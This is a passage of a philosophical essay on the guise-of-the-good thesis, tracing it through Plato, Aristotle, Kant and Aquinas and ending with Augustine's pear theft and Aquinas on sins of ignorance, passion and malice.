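# The Guise of the Good: Whether Every Action Aims at a Perceived Good, in Humans and in Artificial Agents

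## What the claim says

The guise of the good is the thesis in the philosophy of action that people see whatever they desire or intentionally do as good in some respect, even if they are wrong about that. The name comes from a scholastic phrase, *quidquid appetitur, appetitur sub specie boni*, roughly "whatever one desires, one desires under the guise of the good". Versions of the idea go back to Plato and Aristotle, and Aquinas gave it its best-known medieval form. Orsi's *The Guise of the Good: A Philosophical History* follows the doctrine from Socrates to Elizabeth Anscombe, who revived it in the twentieth century. The thesis has had prominent critics since the late 1970s, and philosophers of action still disagree about whether it is true and how to state it.

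Orsi begins his survey article *The Guise of the Good* with something he did while writing it. He got up, went to the medicine cabinet, put drops in his eyes and went back to work. A brain scientist could explain the movements. Someone else could explain that a doctor had told him to use the drops and that he grew up doing what doctors say. Both explanations may be true, but Orsi himself would say that his eyes felt tired and using the drops seemed like a good idea. He argues that an account that omits this does not explain why he used them.

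The same holds when he gets things wrong. He might pick up an irritating saline solution by accident, which is a mistake of fact. Or he might reach for a powerful antibiotic and prefer not to think about its side effects. He is then wrong about what is worth doing, which Orsi describes as a mistake of prudence. In both cases he sees a point in the act, which is to relieve his eyes. He might even use the drops just to make the doctor happy. An observer may think that a poor reason, but if it is Orsi's reason, the explanation has to include it.

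One ordinary case illustrates how we usually make sense of each other, but it cannot establish a universal thesis. The thesis is that desire and intentional action always aim at a perceived good, and most of the dispute is about whether they always do.

Defenders word the thesis differently, but Orsi finds four points on which they normally agree. One is that "good" is an evaluative word. To see resting your eyes as good is to see it as worth doing. You might cite facts in support, such as that the doctor prescribed drops or that the drops have a certain effect on the eye, but noticing those facts is not yet seeing anything as good.

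In this claim, "good" stands for many more specific values, such as the agreeable, the beneficial, the beautiful, the morally right and the lesser evil. A patient who picks the less painful of two treatments acts under the guise of the good, though she likes neither.

The thesis also requires that the agent herself see the good in question. It is satisfied if I want something worthless but see some merit in it, and not satisfied if I want something that is in fact good for me but its goodness plays no part in guiding me. Defenders disagree about what this "seeing" is. On the content version, it is a belief that the act is good, while on the attitude version, desiring or intending is itself a way of taking something to be good.

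Finally, the thesis concerns what desire or action *is*, so it could be false even if most people act for what they see as good. Some defenders regard the connection between desire or action and perceived good as a conceptual truth. Others compare it to the necessity that water is H2O, which people had to discover. A few treat it as a generic truth like "birds lay eggs", which holds although many birds never lay one. On the first two readings, a single clear case of intentional action with no perceived good would refute the thesis. On the generic reading it would not, but then you can't infer from the fact that someone acted intentionally that she saw something good in what she did.

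### Hedonism, egoism and other neighbours

Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure, and want everything else as a means to it. According to Orsi, the guise of the good leaves open what we want for its own sake, and does not treat the good as the object of some master desire on which our other desires depend. The two views would converge only if people desired, and so saw as good, nothing but their own pleasure.

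Kant made a similar separation in *The Critique of Practical Reason*, where he complained that the Latin word *bonum* covers two things for which German has separate words. These are *das Gute*, the good, and *das Wohl*, a person's weal or well-being, which Kant ties to pleasure and pain. He thought the old principle "at least very doubtful" if it means that we desire nothing except with a view to our weal or woe, but certain if it means that, under the direction of reason, we desire only what we esteem good. His example is a man who submits to surgery, which he feels as a bad thing but judges by his reason to be good. Most modern defenders use "good" more broadly than Kant and count the merely agreeable as one form of it, but his distinction still holds.

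The thesis allows for both selfish and unselfish agents, so it does not imply egoism, the view that people only ever pursue their own benefit. Someone who spends the morning pumping water for children in the next village sees something good in the pumping, but it need not be good for her.

The guise of the good does not imply that people act well, or even that they try to act morally. Tenenbaum (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Guise of the Good*, distinguishes it from motivational internalism, roughly the view that anyone who judges an act morally right is to some degree moved to do it. Psychopaths and amoralists pose a difficulty for internalism because they seem to make moral judgments without being moved by them. This doesn't count against the guise of the good, since they may still pursue what seems good to them in some other way.

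In practice, the most harmful confusion is between the thesis and its converse, that people desire whatever they see as good. A deeply depressed person who agrees that seeing her friends would be good, but has no wish to see them, looks like a counterexample to the converse. Her case doesn't count against the thesis itself, because it doesn't involve wanting something she sees no good in. Some philosophers accept both claims, typically because they think that desiring something is the same as its appearing good. Tenenbaum describes this as the more radical version.

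A well-known principle of Donald Davidson's shows how easily the directions get crossed. It runs, in effect:

*If an agent judges x better than y, then she wants to do x more than she wants to do y.*

This principle resembles the guise of the good, but it infers desire from judgment, while the guise of the good requires an inference from desire to evaluation. The principle rules out wanting x more than y while judging y better, because the agent would then also want y more than x, which is impossible. It allows other mismatches between desire and judgment. In Tenenbaum's example, someone thinks giving to Oxfam is exactly as good as giving to the American Heart Association, but prefers giving to the second. The principle also allows someone to want a thing without comparing it to anything or seeing any good in it, and excluding that case requires an argument from desire to evaluation.

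### What must look good, and how good

The thesis can apply to desires, intentions or intentional actions. Tenenbaum applies it to all three. Joseph Raz applies it mainly to intention, and holds that intending something includes believing that it has some value. Davidson concentrated on intentional action, and held that when an agent acted, there was from the agent's point of view "something to be said for the action". Jennifer Hawkins defends the thesis only for desire. Orsi reads Anscombe as applying it to both wanting and acting, but notes that scholars dispute whether she held the thesis.

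If nobody can act intentionally without some desire to do so, then a thesis about all desires also applies to all intentional actions, but the reverse does not follow. A sudden urge that a person disowns and never acts on can therefore be a counterexample to the thesis about desire without affecting the thesis about action. Defenders faced with such counterexamples may want to limit their claim to action, and Tenenbaum's minimal version limits it further, to the *central* cases of intentional action. However, Tenenbaum points out in his handbook chapter *The Guise of the Good* that desires seem to carry some weight in our reasoning about what to do, and a defender who says nothing about desire is badly placed to explain why they should.

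Orsi reports agreement that what an agent aims at need only seem good to them in some respect. A smoker who thinks cigarettes are a terrible idea on balance, but lights one for pleasure, fits the thesis because she sees something good in smoking. She would be a counterexample to the stronger thesis that people do only what they judge best overall, which is close to what Socrates defends in Plato's *Protagoras*. Some defenders use both standards. Tenenbaum holds that a desire presents its object as good in some respect, while an intention is more like a judgment about what is good overall.

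The weaker standard is easier to defend. It requires the agent to see some merit in a thing and pursue it for that merit. A critic will object that this is too easy to meet, since almost anything has some merit, but a merit that a philosopher could supply afterwards is not enough.

### The Greek sources

In Plato's *Meno* (*Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924), Meno proposes that virtue is desiring honourable things and being able to get them. Socrates asks whether some people desire bad things instead, and if so whether they think those things are good or know they are bad. Meno says that both kinds of people exist. Socrates replies that the first kind really desire the good, because they want what they suppose to be good. The second kind, he argues, know that bad things harm whoever gets them, and so know that they will be harmed themselves. But people are miserable in proportion to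 the harm they suffer, and nobody wishes to be miserable, so nobody desires what he knows to be bad. Meno concedes, which undermines his definition, because a desire that everyone shares cannot make one man better than another.

The second half of this argument is weaker. Even if nobody wishes to be miserable, someone may still want a thing he knows will make him miserable. A drinker may want a fourth glass, knowing it will give him a hangover, without wanting the hangover. The argument also works only if "bad" means bad for the person who gets it. The editor of an online excerpt from Plato's *Gorgias* similarly notes that "evil" in that dialogue means harm to the agent, not moral evil. So Plato's arguments lean towards egoism in a way that the general thesis does not.

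The *Gorgias* passage, in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3* (1925), concerns the power of tyrants. Socrates argues that people who take unpleasant medicine wish for health rather than the medicine, and that merchants wish for wealth rather than the dangers of a voyage. Walking, sitting and sailing are neither good nor bad in themselves, and we do them for the sake of something good. A ruler who puts a man to death likewise does it because he thinks it better for himself. If he is wrong about that, Socrates concludes, he has done what he thinks fit but not what he wishes.

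That conclusion goes well beyond the guise of the good. Chafets (2021), in *The Good and Its Guises*, a dissertation on Plato, follows Rachel Barney in separating two claims. On the Appearance Thesis, whenever we act we believe that what we do is good. On the Reality Thesis, all desire is for what is *really* good. Commentators have often dismissed Socrates' argument for the Reality Thesis as incoherent. Chafets defends it by treating the desire as conditional. The ruler wants the execution provided that it is good, and since it is not, he fails to get what he wanted, even if he never finds out. Only the Appearance Thesis is a form of the guise of the good. Chafets thinks Plato meant by it that agents believe their actions are fine and virtuous and fit their own idea of living well. Most commentators read Plato as holding the weaker view that agents believe their actions are valuable in some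 way, which is also the view modern defenders usually adopt.

Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* cautiously, by reporting an opinion. In Ross's translation (1908), every art, inquiry, action and pursuit "is thought to aim at some good". The sentence then moves on to *the* good, at which all things aim. The guise of the good needs only the first half, since every action can aim at some good without all actions aiming at the same one.

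Later in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle takes up a question the *Gorgias* leaves open, whether we wish for the good or for the apparent good, meaning what seems good to us. If we wish for the good, then someone who chooses badly did not really wish for what he chose, which is odd because he plainly wished for something. If we wish for the apparent good, then wish has no natural object, only whatever seems good to each person, and contrary things seem good to different people. Aristotle answers that the object of wish is the good without qualification, but for each person it is the apparent good. The two coincide in a good person, much as wholesome food suits a healthy body while a sick one may need something else. Most people go wrong through pleasure, which looks good when it is not. The thesis has largely kept this form, in which everyone pursues an apparent good but can be right or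 wrong about what is good.

### Kant's two readings

By Kant's day the principle was an old scholastic formula, *nihil appetimus, nisi sub ratione boni*, "we desire nothing except under the guise of the good". Kant remarks in a footnote that it can mean either that we desire something because we represent it to ourselves as good, or that we represent something as good "when and because we desire" it.

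Defenders need the judgment of goodness to come before the desire. Suppose instead that "good", when I use it, means only "what I desire". Thomas Hobbes comes close to this when he writes that whatever a man desires is what he, for his part, calls good. Then "whatever I desire, I see as good" becomes "whatever I desire, I see as something I desire", which is trivially true, so we learn nothing about desire from it. We also lose the distinction between Orsi's two mistakes. He can still pick up the wrong bottle, but he can no longer be wrong in thinking the antibiotic worth taking, because his wanting to take it makes it good by definition.

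One could instead read the reverse order as the causal claim that we first want things and then come to think well of them. That claim is not a tautology, and it may often be true as psychology. But if the thought that something is good results from the desire, it can't explain the desire, which is what it was introduced to do. Tenenbaum compares desire to belief, which aims at a truth that does not depend on our believing it. On the traditional view, desire also aims at something at least partly independent of it.

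Critics have turned this into a dilemma, which Tenenbaum attributes to David Velleman and Peter Railton. If the good is something specific, such as pleasure or knowledge, it is false that every intentional action aims at it. If the good is defined as whatever we aim at, the thesis is trivial. Philip Clark replies that a notion of the good can be general enough to apply to everyone who reasons about what to do and still have a "semantic life of its own". The antibiotic example suggests that we already have such a notion. We can tell Orsi that the antibiotic is not worth taking for tired eyes, however much he wants it, and he can understand us and disagree without either side needing a theory of what all good things have in common.

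## Aquinas's argument that every act aims at a good

Aristotle only reported an opinion that every action aims at some good. Thomas Aquinas, a Dominican theologian of the thirteenth century, tried to prove it, and he made the claim wider. It covers stones, plants and animals as well as people, so that human action becomes one case of how anything acts at all. Aquinas gives the general argument in *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence* and works out the human case in the *Summa Theologiae*, a later textbook of theology that he divided into numbered questions. Put together, the argument runs like this:

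1. Whatever acts tends toward something definite, which is its end. Otherwise it would do no one thing rather than another.
2. A thing tends toward something definite only because that something suits it.
3. Whatever suits a thing is good for it.
4. So whatever acts, acts for a good.
5. A person's will tends toward what her intellect presents to it, and the intellect can be wrong.
6. So whatever a person wills, she apprehends as good, whether or not it is good.

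Only the last line states the guise of the good. The fourth line, if true, also applies to a falling stone, which cannot perceive anything as good.

### Why everything that acts has an end

Aquinas uses "end" at this stage to mean only whatever the agent's inclination goes toward, and an agent is anything that acts, including fire. He says it makes no difference whether the agent knows its end, since the target is the end of both the archer and the arrow's motion. Agents without knowledge still produce specific effects, as heat warms things and cold cools them. The end is sometimes a product, such as a house or a patient's health. When there is no product, as when someone understands something, the activity itself is the end.

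His most important argument here is about indifference. If an agent did not incline toward any definite effect, it would have no more tendency to bring about one result than another. It would not act, then, unless something else directed it toward one. Since agents do act, they must incline toward some definite effect.

In *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, a commentary on Aquinas, Grisez (1965) warns against supposing that everything acts with a purpose in view, which is only the human way of having an end. He gives the example of a spoonful of sugar held over a cup of hot coffee. The sugar is already soluble before it dissolves, and its solubility is a present fact about it that refers to a future process. Grisez holds that every agent has an orientation of this kind. On this reading, the first step of Aquinas's argument is hard to deny. Even a radioactive atom decays into particular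 products, though nothing seems to determine when it decays.

Aquinas also argues for the broader claim that nature acts for ends. We blame a physician for failing to heal someone, but not a builder, because healing is not the builder's end. He infers that wherever we find fault, there must be an end, and adds that we find fault in nature too, as when an animal is born deformed. He is right about the physician. But someone who doubts that nature has ends will also doubt that a deformed birth is a *fault* rather than an unusual result that we dislike, so the argument won't persuade her.

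Aquinas also considers actions that seem to have no end, such as play, contemplation and rubbing one's beard. He says that contemplation is its own end, and that a man may play just for pleasure or so that he can study better afterwards. An itch makes a man rub his beard, and the movement has an end of a sort, though one "quite apart from the order of the intellect". In *Man's Ultimate End*, the question that opens the second part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas defines a human act as one that proceeds from deliberate will. When a man strokes his beard while thinking hard about something else, that is therefore an act of a man but not a human act.

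This restriction is fair, and modern defenders similarly limit the thesis to intentional action. But it does not address acts that people do on purpose but for no reason they can give, which modern critics use against the thesis.

### The archer and the arrow

For Aquinas, a stone and a surgeon both act for ends, but they differ in where their direction comes from. People direct themselves, since they have reason and will and are masters of their own acts. Things without reason get their direction from something else, as an arrow gets its direction from the archer without knowing anything about the target. Aquinas holds that this direction ultimately comes from God.

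Aquinas knew that the comparison between natural things and an arrow is loose. In Question 22 of his *Disputed Questions on Truth*, he calls the arrow's motion violent because the archer drives it without giving it any inclination of its own. A stone, by contrast, falls because of its own heaviness. Natural things cooperate in their own movement through a principle inside them, so Aquinas says that they *tend* toward the good, whereas an arrow merely moves toward its target.

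Animals come in between. A dog perceives food and goes after it, so it apprehends an end. But Aquinas denies that the dog grasps the end *as* an end, meaning as something to achieve by finding means. A person can grasp health this way, since she can think about it in general, ask what would bring it about and compare the answers. This is why Aquinas attributes will only to rational beings. The will's object is good in general, and he thinks that only an intellect can grasp anything general, while an animal's appetite is fixed on particular goods.

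Apprehension also makes mistakes possible. A stone can't make them, because it falls without apprehending anything. Matchulat (2021), in *Thomas Aquinas on Natural Inclinations*, illustrates such mistakes with a dog that smells chocolate. The dog's natural inclinations, such as the one to keep itself alive by eating, are always for things that are really good for it. But a desire that follows from what the dog perceives may be for something harmful, such as the chocolate.

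### From end to apparent good

In the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas argues that whatever an agent acts for is good for it. An agent would not incline toward a thing without some agreement between them, so the thing must be appropriate to the agent, and what is appropriate to something is good for it. He explains what he means by "good", which is not specifically moral, in *Of Goodness In General*, from the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*. A thing is good in so far as it is in some way desirable, and desirable in so far as it is perfect, by which he means complete, because everything desires its own completion. It is complete in so far as it is actual and not merely potential. An eye that sees poorly is a bad eye because it lacks something an eye should have, but it is still good to the extent that it exists and does something.

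In *Question Twenty-One* of the disputed questions, Aquinas defines the good as what perfects something else in the manner of an end. He contrasts it with the true, which perfects an intellect just by being understood, whereas the good has to really exist to perfect anything. For example, understanding what bread is completes your knowledge of it, but you need actual bread for nourishment.

Aquinas then applies this to people in *The Objects of the Will*. The will is a rational appetite, and an appetite is an inclination. Every inclination follows from a form, either one the thing has, such as a stone's heaviness, or one it apprehends. The will follows what the intellect apprehends, so what we will need not be good, only "apprehended under the concept of the good". Someone who eats poison believing it is honey is seeking something good. Aquinas explains sin in a related way. We can also will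 opposites, such as speaking and keeping silent, because either can look good to us. We have a different attitude toward what looks bad, which he calls willing-against.

Aquinas often compares the will with sight. Sight takes whatever it sees as coloured, so colour is its formal object, the aspect under which it takes anything. The formal object of the will is good. He thinks it follows that the first thing a person wills can't be an act of willing, just as the first thing she sees can't be an act of seeing, because there must already be something desirable to will or something visible to see.

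Aquinas supports the claim about people differently in different places. In *The Objects of the Will* he derives it from the claim about everything, arguing that every appetite inclines toward the good and that the will is an appetite. One of the arguments in the *Summa Contra Gentiles* goes in the opposite direction, starting from the premise that an intelligent agent sets itself an end only by considering it as good. It infers that natural things also act for the sake of a good, because their ends come from such an agent. A reader who doesn't believe in natural ends can reject the derivation from appetites in general and keep the premise about intelligent agents, but then the only argument left for that premise is the comparison with sight. The comparison explains what sort of claim the premise is, but it doesn't show that goodness plays the role for the will that colour plays for sight.

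### A chain of means and ends

People deliberately do things they find unpleasant, as Kant's surgical patient does, and Aquinas accounts for this by distinguishing kinds of good. A thing may be pleasant, worth wanting for itself (he calls this the virtuous or noble good), or merely useful. His example of the merely useful is bitter medicine, which people want only because it helps toward something else.

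Aquinas distinguishes the order of intention from the order of execution. Suppose a sick woman wants to be healthy. She needs a medicine for that, and she has to see a physician to get it. Health comes first in the order of intention. In the order of execution, she sees the physician, then drinks the medicine, and health comes last, if it comes at all. Aquinas uses this distinction to answer the objection that an end can't cause an action because it only comes about afterwards. He replies that the end comes first in the agent's intention and causes her action by being what she intends.

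According to Aquinas, a sick woman may want health for weeks before she thinks about treatment, but she can't want medicine as a means without wanting health in the same act, much as nobody sees a colour without seeing light. Socrates said in the *Gorgias* that such patients wish only for health, and Aquinas partly agrees. In the strict sense of "will", she wills only health when she takes the medicine. In a broader sense she also wills the medicine, because being useful is one way of being good. She can therefore see something good in drinking it even though she hates the taste.

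### The first principle of practical reason

The woman's reasoning starts from health as something to get. Aquinas thinks all reasoning about what to do starts this way. He gives the first principle of such reasoning in question 94 of the same part of the *Summa Theologiae*. In Grisez's translation it reads: "Good is to be done and pursued, and evil is to be avoided."

Grisez thinks that many readers misunderstand this principle when they take it as a moral command, "Do good and avoid evil", from which we deduce that we should not steal because stealing is evil. Aquinas compares it with the principle of noncontradiction, that the same thing cannot both be and not be at the same time and in the same respect. We hardly ever use that principle as a premise. It is more like a condition that any thought about how things are has to meet. The practical principle likewise requires that, in thinking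 about what to do, we think of something as to be pursued. The mind can think about a thing in other terms, Grisez says, but then "it will not set out to cause what it thinks."

The good in this principle is much broader than moral good. Aquinas includes in it whatever people are naturally inclined toward. They want to stay alive, as everything tends to preserve itself. Like other animals, they mate and raise their young. And because they have reason, they want to know the truth about God and to live in society. Grisez notes that the familiar command leaves out the word "pursued". He thinks the omission hides the principle's point, since for Aquinas a good is something to pursue before it is a standard for judging actions.

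On this reading, the first principle supports the guise of the good without relying on stones and fire. When I check whether there is sugar in my coffee, my thought has to fit the coffee, but when I decide to sweeten it, the coffee has to come to fit my thought. That won't happen unless I think of sweet coffee as something to bring about. Grisez argues that thinking of something this way means thinking of it as good.

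Interpreters of Aquinas disagree about how much a person has to know to do this, and Matchulat reviews their dispute. Some think we infer what is good for us from what we know about human nature and its powers. Matchulat objects that medieval peasants had no theory of human nature, yet Aquinas thought everyone knows the basic human goods. The inference would also put us in the position of observers of human beings, whereas someone deciding what to do has to consider what *she* can achieve. Whatever Aquinas meant, the guise of the good can be true only if Matchulat is right about this, because most people would hardly ever see something as good if doing so required a theory of human nature.

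### Does "suitable" already mean "good"?

The numbered argument depends on what "suits" means. If "this suits the agent" means only that the agent tends toward it, then things tend only toward what suits them by definition, but we have no reason to think that what suits them is good for them. The dog tends toward the chocolate, which may poison it. If "suits" means something like "benefits", then what suits a thing is good for it, but we need a reason to believe that things tend only toward what benefits them, and that is more or less what the argument was meant to prove.

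A Thomist can reply that suitability is defined independently of what a thing tends toward. Matchulat describes it as a fit between a thing's nature and whatever completes that nature. Eating keeps a dog alive because of what dogs are, and would do so even if the dog had no appetite. Matchulat finds a similar view in the recent philosophers Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson, who hold that what is good for an organism depends on its form of life. On this account, the claim that things tend toward what suits them could be false, so Aquinas offers evidence for it. Leaves grow where they protect the fruit, and animals have organs that protect the animal. Such arrangements occur always or nearly always, while chance events are rare. He concludes that they do not come about by chance, and that nature tends toward what is better.

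This would be a good argument if chance and intention were the only possible explanations, but natural selection is another. It explains why organisms regularly have useful parts without supposing that anything aimed at them. Matchulat answers that God could have worked through evolution, and that one event can have two true explanations. The water on the stove is boiling both because it has reached 100 degrees and because I am making tea. This shows that Aquinas's view is compatible with evolution, which is mainly what Matchulat claims, but it doesn't justify inferring an intention behind useful leaves.

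The chocolate example raises a further problem. Aquinas can say at most that agents that perceive and think tend toward what suits them *or seems to*. For people, then, the question is whether everything we will has to seem good to us, and evidence about leaves can't settle that.

Grisez defends Aquinas differently. He admits there is a circle, since Aquinas says that "end" includes the notion of good and, a little later, that "good" has the character of an end. But he says the circle "is not vicious", because Aquinas is clarifying these notions, not trying to demonstrate anything. Grisez grants that we don't want or enjoy every outcome. But if "good" means what a thing tends toward by its own orientation, whatever an agent acts for is a good for it.

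I see nothing wrong with explaining two very basic notions through each other, but doing so here makes "whatever acts, acts for a good" true by definition, as the thesis was on Hobbes's use of "good". Grisez denies that human reason adopts the objects of our inclinations just because we have them. He thinks reason adopts them because it can understand them as ends. If I can feel an urge to count the tiles on the ceiling and see no point in counting them, then I use "good" to do more than report my urges, and the thesis is not trivial. But then we need an argument that I couldn't count the tiles on purpose even though I see no point in it, and Aquinas's general account of agents does not contain one.

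### The ultimate end

Health can itself be a means. The sick woman may want to get well so that she can work, and want to work so that she can support her children. Aquinas argues that such a chain must end somewhere. If she wanted each thing only for the sake of the next, without end, nothing would give rise to her desire. He says an agent could not begin to act, because nothing moves toward what it cannot reach.

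So far, an ultimate end is just the last in a chain of ends. Aquinas also claims that nobody can have more than one ultimate end at a time, that each of us wills everything else for its sake, and that in one sense it is the same for all of us. He eventually identifies it with God. *Agents, Actions, and Ends* (1999), a study of this part of the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, separates three doubts a reader may have: whether absolutely everything has an end, whether all those ends converge on one, and whether that one is God. The guise of the good is a claim only about desire and action, so someone who holds it can leave all three questions open.

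Aquinas distinguishes the concept of an ultimate end from the thing in which a person looks for it. He thinks everyone has the same ultimate end only in the first sense. Everyone wants to be completely fulfilled, but some people expect riches to fulfill them and others expect pleasure to. Similarly, everyone enjoys sweet things, though one person likes the sweetness of wine best and another that of honey. Aquinas still thinks that some people are right and others wrong. He says the sweetest pleasure is the one that a person with the best taste enjoys most, and the most complete good is the one that a person with well-ordered affections wants.

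He also holds that we can act for our ultimate end without having it in mind, just as a traveller can walk toward a destination without thinking about it at every step. An action doesn't have to lead to something further, either. Games and study are part of the good of the person who enjoys them, and in that sense she pursues them for the sake of her ultimate end.

### One end for each act, or one end for all?

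Anscombe and the logician Peter Geach accused Aristotle of a logical mistake at this point, and Anscombe's objection applies to Aquinas as well. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, sets out its form. Let *Pxy* mean that someone pursues *x* for the sake of *y*, where *x* is an action and *y* an end. The mistake is to go from

∀*x* ∃*y* *Pxy* (for every action there is some end for which someone pursues it)

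to

∃*y* ∀*x* *Pxy* (there is some one end for which people pursue every action).

This is a fallacy. Every letter has an address, but there is no one address to which all letters go.

Aristotle may not have committed the fallacy. *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man* reads him more charitably, taking his claim that we do not choose everything for the sake of something further to mean only that each chain of choices has some end. One chain may end in honour and another in pleasure. On this reading, Aristotle introduces the single highest end in a separate step. MacDonald (1991), in *Ultimate Ends in Practical Reasoning*, defends Aquinas's more refined version of the view against the charge of fallacy and against another of Anscombe's objections, that human actions might have no particular end.

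In one article of *Man's Ultimate End*, Aquinas argues that every chain of ends stops. In the next, he gives three new arguments that a person can have only one ultimate end, so he does not simply infer the second claim from the first. We should therefore ask whether the new arguments are sound.

In his most important argument that a person has only one ultimate end, Aquinas takes an ultimate end to be her complete good, which leaves nothing further to desire. If she had two such ends, each would lack what the other contained, so neither would be complete. This is valid, but "ultimate end" has changed its meaning. In the argument about chains, it meant something that a person wants without wanting it for anything further. Someone may want her children to be happy and also want to play the violin, each for its own sake. Each of these ends a chain, although neither is her complete good.

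Aquinas replies to this objection when he discusses philosophers who named pleasure, tranquillity, the primary blessings of nature, and virtue as ultimate ends. He says that they took the four together as one complete good. We can similarly say that the violinist has one ultimate end, a life that contains both her music and her children's happiness. I think this answers the objection, but it makes the unity of the end rather trivial, because any collection of things counts as one if we are allowed to add them up.

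He gives two other arguments. One is that nature tends toward only one thing, so what we will by nature must be one thing. The other is that everything we can will belongs to a single genus, which must have a single first principle. At best these show that everything we will has something in common. In a later question Aquinas says that the one thing corresponding to the will by nature is good in general, which includes many particular goods. Everything we see is coloured, but we are not always looking at the same coloured thing. Likewise, a man may work, pray and gamble, and see something good in each, without any plan connecting them.

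### Freedom toward partial goods

Still, Aquinas needs the idea of a complete good to explain why we are free. In *Question 10. The manner in which the will is moved*, he argues that the greatest good in view does not compel the will, even though people can will only what they see as good. He distinguishes whether we will anything at all from what we will. No object can force us to will it, because we are always able not to think about it.

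To explain which goods we must will, Aquinas returns to the comparison with sight. If you look at something that is coloured all over, you can't help seeing it, but if it is coloured only in part, you can look at the part without colour and not see the rest. Similarly, if a good were complete from every point of view, anyone who willed anything about it would have to will it and could not will its opposite. Happiness is the only such good, though Aquinas adds that we also necessarily will what happiness requires, such as being alive. Every other good lacks something, so we can attend to what it lacks, regard it as not good in that respect, and reject it.

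The woman with the bitter medicine can think of it as a cure or as something disgusting. She may drink it for her health or pour it away to avoid the taste. In both cases she acts for an apparent good, and nothing about the medicine compels her to do either. So Aquinas can hold that we always act for some good without accepting Socrates's claim in the *Protagoras* that we always do what we judge to be best.

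His account here doesn't explain why she attends to the cure rather than the taste. If she does so because attending to the cure seemed better to her, that is another partial good she could have set aside, and we can ask why she attended to that one. If instead nothing about how things seemed to her determined what she attended to, then the good she perceived explains what she saw in drinking the medicine, but not why she drank it when she could have poured it away.

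## Wrongdoing, and the medieval dispute over choosing evil as evil

If people choose only what looks good to them, it is hard to see why we blame them for doing wrong. A thief who took money because taking it seemed good to him made a mistake, and we usually correct mistakes rather than punish them. Socrates more or less accepted this, and held that all wrongdoing is a kind of ignorance. Medieval theologians could not, since they believed that God justly punishes sinners. They had to explain how someone can knowingly do wrong while aiming at an apparent good, or give up the claim that people always aim at one.

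### Augustine's pears

The best-known case comes from Augustine's *Confessions, Book II*, where he recalls a theft from his sixteenth year. Late one night, he and some friends shook a pear tree near his family's vineyard and carried off huge loads of fruit. They ate a few pears and threw the rest to the pigs, and they enjoyed it all the more because they had no right to do it. Augustine was neither hungry nor poor, the pears did not look or taste especially good, and he had plenty of better ones. He writes, "It was foul, and I loved it," and insists that he wanted the theft and not the pears.

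If we take Augustine at his word, his theft of the pears is a counterexample to the guise of the good. He finds this puzzling, because he thinks that crimes have motives. When we hear that a man has committed murder, we don't believe it until we learn that he might have wanted the victim's wife or estate, feared the victim, or wanted revenge. Even the Roman conspirator Catiline, who had a reputation for being cruel for no reason, wanted to keep in practice so that he could seize Rome and win honours, power and wealth. Catiline did not love his crimes, so he is easier to understand than the boy who stole the pears.

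Augustine looks for what he could have seen in the theft. He suggests that every vice imitates something that belongs to God, as pride imitates God's greatness and curiosity imitates God's knowledge. On this view, a thief who gets away with it poorly imitates omnipotence, because he does as he likes and nobody stops him. Augustine also considers the company of the other boys, and is sure that he would not have stolen alone. He remembers laughing because people had no idea what the boys were doing and would have been furious. He adds that when others say "let's go, let's do it", we are ashamed not to be shameless. He doesn't settle on any of these explanations, and ends by asking who can untangle such a knot.

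The comparison with omnipotence is the weakest of them as a defence of the thesis. The thesis requires that the agent himself see the good, and we have no reason to believe that the boy thought anything like this comparison, which Augustine made as a bishop in his forties. The company and the laughter are better candidates, because he remembers enjoying them at the time. They also explain why it mattered that the theft was wrong. Some people go to horror films because the films are frightening, which normally puts people off, but they go for the thrill. Augustine may likewise have stolen *because* stealing was wrong, without wanting it simply as something bad. We can't be sure of this, since he says that he loved the fault itself, and he is the only witness. But he also asks, as if he could hardly believe it, whether he could have liked what was unlawful only because it was unlawful.

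### Ignorance, passion and malice

In *Malice as a Cause of Sin*, a question of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas traces wrongdoing to defects in the powers from which human acts come. A defect in the intellect produces sins of ignorance, a defect in the sentient appetite (the power by which we feel lust and anger) produces sins of passion, and a defect in the will produces sins of malice. In all three cases the sinner pursues some apparent good, so Aquinas needs to explain why we may still blame her.

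Ignorance excuses people only some of the time. A host who serves his guest poison, believing it to be honey, is not to blame for the death if he took proper care. Aquinas fully excuses a person only if he could not have discovered the relevant fact even after taking due precautions. A host who never looked at the label is therefore not fully excused.

Sins of passion are harder to explain, because the sinner seems to know better. In *Whether the reason can be overcome by a passion, against its knowledge*, Aquinas says that Socrates was partly right, since nobody wills what is bad unless it appears good in some respect. But experience shows that many people act against what they know. Aquinas's explanation is that we can know something without using it, as a geometer knows theorems he isn't thinking about. Someone can also know a general rule and fail to apply it to the act in front of him.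 Passion causes this by distracting him, by pulling him against the rule, and by changing his body so that he can't reason freely, as sleep and drink do.

Ordinary reasoning about what to do combines a general premise with a particular one. Aquinas takes from Aristotle the idea that a man in the grip of passion has two of each. He gives only the general ones, but the others are easy to supply:

- No fornication is lawful.
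- This would be fornication.
- Pleasure is to be pursued.
- This would be pleasant.

The first two propositions imply that he should not do it, and the last two imply that he should. While the passion lasts, it keeps him from drawing the conclusion of the first two, so he reasons from the last two. He has not forgotten that fornication is wrong. He may even say that he shouldn't be doing this, but Aquinas compares him to a drunk who utters profound words and is in no condition to judge them.

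This fits the guise of the good, since the act looks good to him as something pleasant. But it makes him rather like a man who is drunk or asleep, so we might wonder whether he is to blame. Aquinas thinks passion lessens his guilt without removing it. As long as he can reason, he can drive the passion away by turning to other thoughts, and his limbs don't move unless his reason consents. If love or anger sends him completely mad, he is innocent, provided the madness came from an illness or something similar. If he brought it on himself, he is to blame for what he does, like someone who got drunk on purpose.

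That seems right about a man who loses his temper and could have left the room, but less convincing about a calm person who says an act is wrong, evidently understands what she is saying, and does it anyway. On several modern accounts of weakness of will, her knowledge need not have lapsed.

Aquinas also describes some of these people as acting from settled malice (*ex certa malitia*). By this he means knowingly doing something bad for the sake of a lesser good that one loves more, rather than acting out of spite. He compares such a person to a man who doesn't want to lose a limb but agrees to an amputation because he loves his life more. The amputation is a sensible exchange, but the malicious person makes the same kind of exchange with his loves in the wrong order, and gives up his friendship with God, say, to keep his money. Aquinas's example is a lustful man who would prefer to have his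 pleasure without offending God but, since he can't, would rather offend God than go without the pleasure.

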